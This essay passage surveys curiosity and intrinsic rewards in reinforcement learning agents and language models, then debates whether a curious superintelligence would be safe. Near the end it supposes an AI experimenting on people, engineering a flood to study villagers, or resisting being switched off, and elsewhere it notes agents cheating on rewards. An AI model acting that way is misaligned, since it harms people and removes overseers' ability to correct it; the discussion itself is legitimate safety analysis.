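In the first three games, points are rare and the bonus made an enormous difference. In Pong, the single policy trained with the bonus lost badly, though the learner without the bonus had mastered the game. Learning 32 policies fixed this, but the agent still did worse at Beam Rider than without the bonus. The results are averages of only three runs, and those for Pitfall! varied widely. On the games with rare points, a maximum weight of 0.3 did better on average than 0.2 or 0.5, so the useful range was narrow.

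Never Give Up beat the human score in 51 of 57 Atari games. R2D2, the learner it was built on, had already done so in 52 without a curiosity bonus, and with a higher median score. The bonus let the agent succeed at some games but made it fail at others.

Agent57, published later that year, estimates future points and future bonuses with separate networks, because a single network struggles to represent both when they differ greatly in size. This change improved play in the game Surround from random to nearly perfect. Agent57 also has a controller that chooses a policy for each episode, which sets the weight on interest and how far ahead the agent looks. The controller learns from game points alone. In several games, it began with policies that gave interest a high weight and looked only a short way ahead, then moved to policies that looked further ahead and gave most of the weight to points.

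Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human score in all 57 games. It did so in 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, about 41 years of continuous play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) built on Agent57 and aimed to reduce the amount of practice needed.

Curiosity explains only part of the success, because some failures that looked like a lack of interest came from giving too little weight to later rewards. In Skiing, the player learns how well she did only at the end of the run, and an agent without curiosity also beat the human score when its discount factor was 0.9999. When Badia and colleagues gave their learner without curiosity a controller that chose only how far ahead to look, the learner beat the human score in 54 games.

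### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

If a designer adds an interest bonus only to help with the task, the bonus shouldn't change which policy is best. Added rewards often do change it. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

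Ng, Harada and Russell found the general remedy in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, the added reward is

F = dΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where d is the discount factor. Suppose that d is 0.9, and that the far side of the cyclist's loop has a potential of 1 and the near side 0. Riding to the far side pays 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Riding back pays 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 when discounted by one step, so the loop gains the cyclist nothing. Over a whole life, the added rewards cancel in the same way:

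(dΦ₁ − Φ₀) + d(dΦ₂ − Φ₁) + d²(dΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

Here Φ₀ is the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ that of the next, and so on. The potentials must not grow without limit, and if the episode ends, the final potential must count as 0. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy, and adding it doesn't change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

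Most curiosity bonuses don't have this form. An agent gets a reward for entering a new room and keeps it after leaving, so a policy that visits more new rooms collects a larger total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists counting, prediction error and random network distillation among the bonuses that can change the best policy. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds E3B and NovelD, two newer bonuses for novelty within an episode.

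The problem goes away in the long run if the bonus fades to zero, because only the task reward remains. A count-based bonus fades in a small world once the agent has visited every state many times. A prediction-error bonus won't fade in front of a television showing random static, and the bonus in Never Give Up never fades because it resets every episode.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make the potential depend on what the agent has experienced instead of where it is. For example, the potential could be the number of different squares the agent has visited. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from the first square to a second gives a bonus of 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, whereas standing still gives −0.01. Once the agent has visited all 225 squares of a room, every action, including standing still, gives 0.99 × 225 − 225 = −2.25, so the bonus no longer influences its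 choices. Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus of this kind leaves the best final policy unchanged if the potential never falls and has an upper limit.

Another method gives the agent any ordinary bonus during the episode and subtracts the total at the end. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this in a small world where an agent must carry a key to a door and then reach a goal. They also subtracted the average bonus at each step, so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid ending the episode. Without a bonus, the agent usually ran out of time after 640 steps. With a large ordinary bonus, it learned to reach the goal in 62 steps on average, after about 6 million steps of training. With the corrected bonus, it needed 51 steps, after about 1.3 million steps of training.

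The correction failed in a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent never scored a point (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*). Later rewards count for less, so the final subtraction has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step takes a penalty of about 23,000. The researchers also tried reducing the bonus steadily to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Reducing the bonus to zero preserved the guarantee about the best policy, but the agent still needed the curiosity bonus to get anywhere near that policy.

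Their own method compares the agent's estimates of future points and future bonuses. If the bonus would draw the agent to an action that is worse for points, the method reduces the bonus just enough to prevent this, and when necessary it raises the bonus for good actions. The most successful version, which phases in the correction during training, beat ordinary random network distillation over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). Of the methods they tested on the game, only this one kept the guarantee and improved on the uncorrected bonus, though the guarantee depends on the agent's estimates being accurate.

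A bonus that can't change the best policy also can't make an agent value interest for its own sake. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent given potential-based shaping, the 1999 method, learns exactly as it would if it had started with different estimates of how good each action was. The added reward therefore gives the agent a head start but no lasting motive. A designer who wants a lasting motive has to let the agent sacrifice some task performance, and when the two rewards are summed, the weight on interest determines how much.

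### How far a fixed reward gets alone

The alternative is to leave interest out and rely on the task's reward. *Reward is enough* proposes the hypothesis that maximising a simple reward in a complicated world can require many abilities. Even if a squirrel only wants food, getting as much as possible requires it to recognise good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead rivals who might steal them. Silver and colleagues don't promise that a learner would acquire such abilities in any reasonable amount of time.

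In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems will increasingly learn from their own actions, because human data can't take them much beyond what people already know. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more while learning to prove theorems. They propose rewards based on measurable results, such as exam marks or a user's heart rate. They also suggest that users' feedback could change how a system combines these measurements. People would then keep correcting the goal, which makes the proposal a weaker case for a fixed reward than it first appears.

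The main current test of the idea is training language models on problems with checkable answers. A model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This training has greatly improved models' mathematics and programming, but it also tends to make their attempts more alike.

Researchers measure this variety by the model's entropy, the average uncertainty in its choice of the next word or part of a word:

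H = Σ p log(1/p)

with the sum running over the possible choices and p standing for the probability of each. With natural logarithms, e^H is roughly the number of options the model is really choosing between. If four words are equally likely, it is 4. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 1.2.

Suppose a model uses algebra in 60% of its attempts at some type of problem and draws a diagram in the other 40%, and both methods work equally often. The reward is no higher if the model keeps both. If algebra happens to succeed more often in one batch, training makes algebra more likely in the next. Nothing in the reward restores the balance, and a method the model has stopped trying can't be rewarded. When the model later gets a problem that needs a diagram, all its attempts may fail in the same way, leaving it no success to learn from.

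Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless the researchers did something to preserve it. They also found that a model's test score R followed the formula

R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants for a given model and training set. With invented values of 5 and 55 percentage points, a model choosing between four options would score 35%, and one choosing between 1.2 would score 49%. With no variety left, it would score 50% and stop there. On this account, the model improves by using up its variety, and it can't improve further once that is gone.

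Cui and colleagues found that a fixed reward for entropy isn't enough to prevent the collapse, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Making the model choose its words more randomly only delays the collapse, according to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

More selective remedies depend on what causes the collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces it mainly to the words in better-than-average answers, which training makes more likely, and changes how much those words count. *UloRL* (2025) attributes it only to the words in correct answers that the model was already nearly certain to choose. When the researchers left these words out of training, entropy rose instead of falling in all three models they tested. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic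 and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes the collapse partly to the choice of problems, and uses how much a model's answers vary in meaning to decide what it should practise.

Curiosity bonuses are another remedy. *CDE* (2025) gives a model extra reward for answers it considered improbable, and for answers for which several estimates of likely success disagree. It reports a gain of about 3 points on problems from an American mathematics competition, compared with standard training. The 2026 survey describes related methods that reward answers a model has rarely given, or that differ from others in the same batch, and reports that they improve accuracy while preserving variety. Choosing problems by expected learning progress, as Gu and colleagues' curator does, can also help, though not on every set of problems.

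These gains are useful but modest, and few of the methods reward interest in the sense that matters here. A model that wrote random words would have very high entropy, just as a noisy television is endlessly surprising. Variety helps the model only because the check for correct answers picks out the good attempts, and most of these systems use interest as a means to the fixed reward.

Language models have continued to improve despite losing variety, but people keep supplying them with harder problems, new kinds of tasks and better ways to check answers. The rule "1 for a correct answer" stays the same while the range of problems it applies to grows. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a fixed reward is enough to prevent stagnation. To test that, someone would have to stop adding problems and see whether the model levelled off.

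### Choosing between the designs

Making interest the only goal removes the conflict over weights but doesn't guarantee that the agent learns as much as it could. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then stays dark. Or it can keep the display on and watch random digits and colours, whose probabilities it already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way, so it learns strictly more about its world by inspecting.

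Over a long enough run, an agent rewarded for rare observations, for surprise, or for the ability to affect what it will observe keeps the display on. Some rewards for changes in belief can also lead an agent to prefer a long series of small discoveries to learning everything at once. Viteri and colleagues prove that rewarding total information gain avoids such mistakes when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent doesn't discount the future. Their results concern the best policy for each reward, but a real learner might inspect the alarm by accident.

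Interest alone can produce useful behaviour when exploring happens to lead to success. Without any points from the game, Never Give Up averaged more than the human score on five Atari games. But its designers had to pick those games, and a designer with a particular job to do can't count on exploration to accomplish it. Combining interest with a fixed reward is more sensible when success is rare and she can check for it. If success is common, adding interest may only distract the agent.

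The table also includes open-ended task generation, which can work with any of these rewards because it changes what the agent has to do.

| | Fixed reward | Interest as the only goal | Mixture | Open-ended task generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Likely once further search isn't worth the cost | Unlikely while there is more to learn, but noise can trap the agent | Depends on the weight and on whether the bonus fades | Unlikely while new tasks keep coming |
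| Arrested learning | Common if success is rare or attempts lose their variety | Less likely with learning progress or information gain than with surprise | Less likely than with a fixed reward if success is rare | Happens when tasks become too easy, too hard or too alike |
| Monotonous outcome | Possible if the goal favours it | Possible if one subject stays interesting | Possible for either reason | Possible, since varied tasks can have similar results |
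| Usefulness to the designer | High if the reward captures what she wants | Low unless her aims happen to coincide with the agent's interests | High with a good weight, poor with a bad one | High if the tasks resemble the work she needs |
| Resistance to gaming | Good where she can check success reliably | Poor for surprise or a judge's ratings, better in theory for information gain | The agent can exploit either reward or neglect the task for the bonus | Depends on the checks for success and on how the system chooses tasks |
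| Present evidence | Strong in board games and on checkable problems, with people supplying most of the problems | Mostly video games, small robots and theory | Strong in Atari games, early and modest for language models | Promising in simulations and programming, but runs level off or end too soon to tell |

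## Testing whether the agent keeps going, and why

After choosing a reward and building an agent, a designer still has to find out whether it works. The agent can keep going for reasons unrelated to interest, or stop for reasons that more interest wouldn't fix.

### Measuring stagnation

Suppose she leaves the agent in a simulated workshop for a hundred days. To measure repetition, she decides in advance how much detail to record, for example "built a bridge" rather than every movement of its gripper. She then counts how many of each week's activities the agent had already done in an earlier week. To measure the variety of its results, she compares what is in the workshop at the end of each week. An agent that kept inventing new ways to make titanium cubes would rarely repeat an activity, but its results would show little variety.

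Learning is harder to measure because the agent's work may become more difficult as the agent improves. At the end of each week, she can copy the agent, give the copy a fixed amount of practice at a task the original never does, and record how fast the copy improves. She then deletes the copy, so the original learns nothing from the test. For comparison, she gives a newly built agent the same practice.

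If the copy still learns quickly but the original has stopped improving, the fault may be in the original's reward, planning or supply of tasks. She can put a new object, such as a magnet, in the workshop and see whether the agent investigates it. If so, the agent had probably run out of things to learn. If the copy has also become slow to learn, the agent may have lost the ability to learn, and making it more interested won't restore that ability.

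### When a network can no longer learn

Researchers use the term "loss of plasticity" for a network getting worse at learning new things. It differs from forgetting because it can happen whether or not the network remembers what it learned before.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart photographs of two kinds of object, chosen from 1,000 kinds, such as cats and houses or stop signs and school buses. The tasks didn't get harder, so worse results on later tasks meant the network was getting worse at learning. On early tasks, it correctly classified up to 88% of images it hadn't seen before. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, one of the simplest kinds, or worse, depending on the settings.

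Another experiment used 100 kinds of object and added five at a time. The task gets harder as kinds are added, so Dohare and colleagues compared the network with one they retrained from scratch at each stage. The original network's earlier training helped it initially, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained network's.

In the most relevant experiment for an agent, a simulated ant-shaped robot received a reward for walking forwards efficiently. On a floor that never changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, so a designer who stopped the test before the collapse would have seen only progress. After 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode, although walking still earned the same reward.

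A robot that walks badly also collects less useful data, so curiosity might have helped it somewhat. The experiments with photographs avoid this complication because the researchers chose every image. These experiments suggest that the problem was in the network, where many neuron-like units had become inactive or redundant.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces a little-used unit. It keeps a running score u for each unit:

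u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of its outgoing connections. A unit with a low score contributes little to the rest of the network. The algorithm gives it new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing ones to zero, so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while. In a layer of 512 units, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

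This eliminated the loss in the experiment with 100 kinds of object. Together with a small penalty on large connections, it also kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps. With the penalty alone, the network that compared two kinds of object kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks. None of these remedies gives the agent a new motive.

The best remedy may depend on the system. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization, a common way of keeping a network's signals at a steady size, made plasticity loss worse. But *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, recommends trying some forms of normalization first, because they often work as well as more specialized methods. It also says that nobody can yet predict which environments will cause severe plasticity loss, so the designer has to keep testing.

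Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models. They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight. The other languages helped most of the models at first, but every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters after the seventh. The start of the decline roughly followed the formula

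T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by only about 77%. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

That prediction is uncertain because the largest model Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested had 314 million parameters, and the effects were small. Three models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task can't be the whole explanation. They also measured inactive units and other signs inside the networks, but none reliably tracked the decline, so the designer can't replace the learning test by inspecting the network.

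Loss of plasticity can't explain every agent that stops learning. Developers usually stop changing a language model's connections before they release it, and the agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island learned only by writing notes. One of those agents never recorded how to jump while moving, and it must have missed this for some reason other than loss of plasticity.

### Offering useless information at a price

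A good planner investigates whatever might help with its goal, which can look exactly like interest. The designer can tell the two apart by offering information that doesn't help. Suppose the agent earns points by sorting parcels, and it can give up c points to open a window and see how the conveyor belt works. Nothing it sees will affect its later points. An agent that wants only points will refuse whenever c is above zero. If the agent accepts, it values the view at c points or more, and the designer can find out how much more by raising c until it refuses.

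The agent has to believe that the information is useless, because otherwise paying for it may be a sensible gamble. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the view will later earn it 100 points, it should pay up to 1 point to look. To rule this out, the designer can make the offer after the last parcel, when the agent can no longer use what it learns. Or she can repeat the offer many times and see whether the agent stops paying after it has had the chance to learn that looking never helps.

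She should also vary what is behind the window. She could tell the agent beforehand whether it will see all zeros, random coin tosses, or an unfamiliar pattern it could learn.

| What moves the agent | Pays to see zeros | Pays to see coin tosses | Pays to see the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | No | No | No |
| Surprise | No | Yes | Yes, until it has learned it |
| Learning | No | No | Yes, until it has learned it |
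| A habit of opening windows | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the first two screens, she could mistake a habit for interest.

People often pay for useless information. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016), volunteers played a series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for the result, they could watch one of two sets of five cards turn over. One set revealed whether they had won, and the other was meaningless. The researchers told them their choice couldn't affect the result.

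The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the volunteers paid only if they won. A 5-cent card therefore cost them 2.5 cents on average, a quarter of the lottery's expected value of 10 cents. In the first experiment, 40 volunteers chose the informative cards in 44% of trials and gave up nearly 3% of their available winnings. They chose these cards less often as the price rose, but some still paid 5 cents. Their willingness to pay didn't change significantly over seven rounds, so they probably weren't paying because they mistakenly hoped the information would be useful.

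But they may not have been interested in the cards. Bennett and colleagues explained the results best with a model in which people dislike remaining uncertain. It fitted 37 of the 40 volunteers better than a model in which information has only practical value. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted even strong pain in nearly half of trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery immediately. The amount of money at stake affected their choices, which suggests that they cared about the prize rather than the coins.

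*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) found that about 17% of participants were willing to pay for information relevant to choosing a school even when they had no chance of admission, and so nothing to gain from it. These people also tended to pay more than other participants for useful information, and the amounts they paid were further from the theoretical optimum. An interest-driven agent might likewise put too much effort into getting information that its designer wants it to have.

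The designer could distinguish interest from a dislike of uncertainty by offering to sell the agent a puzzle it has never heard of. Buying the puzzle would raise a new question instead of settling an old one, so an agent that only wanted relief from uncertainty would have no reason to buy it. Refusal wouldn't prove a lack of interest, because the agent might value the puzzle at less than the price or be interested in something else.

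### Removing the reward, or making it equal

The designer could also stop giving points for parcels. An agent that wanted only points would then have no reason to do one thing rather than another, whereas an interest-driven agent would still have a reason to explore. But an agent that can no longer learn might keep sorting parcels out of habit, so she has to let it keep learning and wait to see which activities fade. Even then, an activity may survive because nothing has trained the agent to stop it.

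In another test, the designer offers the agent two tasks with the same reward, effort and chance of success. One is always the same, and the other contains something to learn. If the agent reliably chooses the task it can learn from, whatever order the designer lists them in, reward doesn't explain its choice. That task might teach a skill useful later, so the designer should also offer the choice at the end of the run, when the agent would have no further use for the skill.

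When two jobs offer the same reward, even a very weak preference can determine which one the agent chooses. An experimenter can measure the preference's strength by raising the reward for the dull job. If the agent switches only when the dull job offers 3 points more, it values the other job's interest at about 3 points.

These tests can show what the agent is drawn to, but not whether those things deserve its attention. An agent might give up a fortune to study the bureaucracy's rules about its forms, even if the rules aren't worth studying. The tests also can't show whether the agent enjoys anything.

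### What language models do without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested what six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI do when nobody gives them a task. Each model had a memory and could send messages to a human operator. Whenever a model finished a response, the software started it again with its earlier notes. Szeider ran each model three times, with ten rounds per run.

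Seven of the eighteen agents gave themselves projects. One, using OpenAI's o3, read up on algorithms inspired by ant colonies and proposed a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote a simulation it couldn't run and found four mistakes by working through the code. Four agents experimented on themselves. One predicted it would begin the next round by sending a message, but began by reading its notes and called the failed prediction a "fascinating result". The other seven philosophized about their own nature. All the agents using GPT-5 or o3 chose projects, and all those using Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy.

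The experiment doesn't show that the models were interested in these things. Szeider told them they could do what they wanted, but also that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and must choose what to explore. When one agent asked about its purpose, the operator encouraged it to investigate whatever interested it. The consistency between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Szeider set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness. Szeider thinks the behaviour most likely comes from training on human writing.

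Another of Szeider's results supports this explanation. He asked each model to rate how much it experienced, from 1 (nothing) to 10 (as much as a human). He then gave each model the histories of agents that had used other models and asked again. Grok 4 rated itself 1 when continuing its own histories but an average of 9.3 when continuing those of Claude Sonnet 4. The ratings evidently depended heavily on the character whose story the model was continuing. A model's claim to be fascinated might depend on the character in the same way.

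Anthropic has reported that when copies of Claude talk freely to each other, they often drift towards the topic of consciousness and then into what it calls a "spiritual bliss attractor state", with much gratitude and mystical language. This pattern may not show what Claude finds interesting. An agent motivated by learning would probably change the subject, because there is little to learn from exchanging thanks or from conversations that keep ending in the same place.

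Choices are better evidence than conversation. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first asked several Claude models what they would most like to talk about. They then put each model in a virtual house with four rooms. One room contained letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others contained coding problems, repetitive tasks or insults. They assigned the rooms at random in each session and gave the model a tour. After letting it move freely, they added costs and rewards.

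The models' choices often matched their stated preferences, though more closely for some models and conditions than others. In a separate questionnaire about well-being, the models' answers changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning. Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they measured welfare. Agreement between words and choices also doesn't rule out imitation, since a model playing someone who loves philosophy would say so and go to the philosophy room.

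Requiring the agent to give something up for information doesn't completely solve this problem. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) reports an experiment in which language models played for points and were told that some choices would bring pain or pleasure. Some models gave up points when the described pain or pleasure was strong enough. But the pain existed only in the description, and the points may have meant just as little to the models. Similarly, a model might give up points for information because a curious character would.

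The questions a model asks are weak evidence too. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) sorts language models' questions, separating curious ones from other conversational habits, and finds that some of the questions can encourage people to stay curious. Developers therefore have a reason to make models ask such questions whether or not the models care about the answers.

Training may also affect a model's answers about itself. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7, the model in Cloos and colleagues' main experiment, responds to questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. In a later post, *Claude Opus 5*, he notes that Opus 5 did better than any other recent Claude model on Anthropic's welfare tests, but he suspects it is mainly the best at taking tests. He also reports that another model, Mythos Preview, told Anthropic's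 welfare team that such assessments couldn't be trusted. This is one critic's interpretation, and he says nobody knows exactly what happened in training.

A preference can come from training and still be real, just as evolution gave monkeys a real curiosity. But training can also teach a model to talk about preferences that have little effect on what it does. The evidence of interest would be stronger if a model kept choosing the same kind of activity under many different instructions, including instructions to play someone easily bored. It would be stronger still if the model gave up meaningful progress toward its goal to pursue patterns that people don't write about as interesting, because imitation would then explain much less of its behavior. The evidence so far shows that some models have fairly consistent tendencies, but not that interest causes them.

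### Whether only living things can care

Some philosophers would say no such test could succeed, because only a living thing can care about anything. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) bases care on two facts about living in the physical world: damage can make it harder for a body to maintain itself, and the body may eventually fail to do so. A program with nothing to lose seems to have no reason to care what happens.

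In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) thinks self-maintenance isn't enough. A designer could program an agent to keep its temperature and energy within safe limits, but this would be one more rule imposed from outside. Kiefer thinks the important thing is how thinking relates to the physical material that does it. In a living brain, small random fluctuations help to produce thoughts and actions. A digital computer is built to suppress such fluctuations so that each part reliably represents a 0 or a 1. Kiefer compares the computer to a sign with letters made of fire, where the message depends only on the shape of the letters, so anything else that glowed would work as well.

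On this view, a digital agent can have something like knowledge, because almost any physical trace can store information, but it can't have desires, which have to arise from the system's own activity. Like the titanium-cube maximiser, it also can't have a reason to change its most basic goal. Kiefer expects such agents to cheat to get their rewards, and thinks living things can avoid this because their drives are never completely fixed. Artificial agents might still be possible, but they would need hardware that used its own fluctuations to think.

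Functionalists reply that a desire is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. To be interested in beetles is to be in a state that makes one look for beetles, learn about them and give up other things to do so. If a machine has a state that does all this, it is interested in beetles. Even if the current in a computer doesn't care about the message, that doesn't show that the computer has no interests, because the chemicals in a person's neurons don't care about beetles either.

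Dohare and colleagues conclude that a network needs a continuing source of random variation to keep learning, which fits Kiefer's emphasis on fluctuations. But their networks were ordinary software, which suggests that the variation doesn't have to come from living matter or special hardware.

Kiefer mentions the suggestion that drawing random numbers from hardware fluctuations would be a first step towards the right kind of machine. A robot that did this would do as well on every test described above as an otherwise identical robot that used a good pseudorandom generator. If the first robot were closer to caring than the second, their behaviour wouldn't reveal it. That difference wouldn't matter to a designer who wanted an agent that kept learning, but it could matter a great deal to one who wondered whether things could go well or badly for her agent.

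Kiefer's prediction about cheating is easier to examine. Orseau and colleagues' information-gain agent is a counterexample, though only in theory, because it has no reason to cheat even though a mathematical formula defines it completely. People also cheat on their rewards by taking drugs, as Kiefer acknowledges.

A functionalist could answer the argument from self-maintenance by building a robot that has to find its own power and repair itself. *Artificial Id* (2026) reports a smaller step, in which an artificial controller developed an adaptive drive from the consequences of its actions, without a task-specific goal. The paper does not claim that the controller has a point of view. It proposes connecting such a drive to a general-purpose reasoner but reports no test of the combination.

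Even if a machine had to be alive to care about anything, being alive wouldn't be enough to make it interested. The need to survive gives a creature an instrumental reason to learn what helps it survive. An adult sea squirt keeps itself alive, but few people would think it finds anything interesting.

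## Judging whether such an agent would be safe for people

An agent that passed every test for genuine interest could still be dangerous. Some people who have thought about curious machines expect instead that interest would make them safe.

### Why a curious machine might spare people

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, began with this idea. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that Musk said in a July 2023 talk that the safest AI would be a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" one that tried to understand the universe. He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, since all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than we are. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk as adding that this was better than programming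 morality into a machine, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

Musk gave a fuller version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist to do so, so it will want intelligence to survive and spread. It will want many kinds of intelligence. It will also want to know what becomes of humanity, which it can't find out if it kills everyone. It would gain very little by killing everyone, because Earth's material would add only a few robots to an enormous number of similar ones, while the information associated with humanity would be lost.

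This argument only requires the machine to find people slightly interesting, not to be kind. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so a machine that could use the rest of the solar system would give up very little by leaving us alone.

Schmidhuber similarly expects superintelligent AI scientists to be fascinated by their own origins and therefore to want to protect life, according to VoiceRank's summary of a podcast interview. danieltjw's "interesting world hypothesis" goes further, predicting that independent AIs will want people to have more autonomy because free people make a more stimulating environment. Harming people, or the living things they depend on, would then be against the AI's own interest.

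Musk presents his plan as a matter of probabilities. He thinks people can't stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so the best they can do is try to give it good values. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* quotes Rob Bensinger's reply that people could instead call for an international ban on building superintelligent AI.

Understanding the universe was still the official aim in 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, planned to absorb xAI, and wrote in its stock-market filing that AI would help it "to understand the true nature of the universe", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*. SpaceXAI's web page *Understand the Universe* describes its chatbot, Grok, as designed "to maximize truth and objectivity". A machine could do that by answering honestly, without wanting to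 find anything out.

Musk no longer seems to rely on curiosity alone. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he also wants AI to have American values such as freedom of thought and action, which he said were not held worldwide. This requires choosing whose morality to use, a choice that curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary. TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi* reports that he has also suggested that companies ask their rivals to test a new model before its release. Such tests could help whether or not the model was curious.

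### Scientists and fruit flies

Alexander objects that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly as a result. An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering more interesting than their happiness. It might let half the world flourish and make the other half suffer, to compare them. It might also care about only some aspects of people. If fingerprints turned out to be the most complex thing about people, and food the most predictable, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

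The best reply is that interfering with something can spoil it as an object of study. Birdwatchers sit in hides because birds behave differently when they know someone is there. People kept in tanks would probably do fewer interesting things than free people, as the interesting world hypothesis implies. When interviewer Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that we could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them instead.

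But curiosity motivates both birdwatchers, who observe, and fruit-fly researchers, who experiment. An agent could learn more by doing both, so it might leave some people alone and experiment on the rest. Chimpanzees are endangered despite protected areas, and people protect them partly out of sympathy, which a curious machine may not have. Schmidhuber himself describes curiosity as needing restraint. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he compares teaching AI to raising children, whom we let explore but punish if they burn ants with a lens.

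Such an agent would also limit people's freedom, because interest would give it a reason to let them be unpredictable but not to let them be dull, and certainly not to let them switch it off. For example, if the people of a village had lived contentedly in the same way for centuries, and the agent had already learned all it could from them, it might learn more by causing a flood and watching how they coped.

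### When the agent has learned enough

Alexander also expects a curious AI to lose interest in human happiness once the AI understands it. He gives the example of scientists who have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, seen what happened, and gone back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. Schmidhuber similarly says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber* that AIs will be fascinated by life at first, but will lose interest once they understand it and then learn most from other AIs.

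People keep producing new things, and human culture is one of the best examples of open-endedness, so an AI that stopped watching would miss whatever came next. It might still stop, because it would compare what it could learn from us with what it could learn from something else. Suppose people teach it 100 units in the first year and half as much each year after that, while another use of the same resources would teach it 5 units every year. People teach it 6.25 units in the fifth year but only about 3.1 in the sixth, so it switches in the sixth year even though it could still learn from them. It may also find our new work less new than we do, just as a professor learns little from a beginner's essay.

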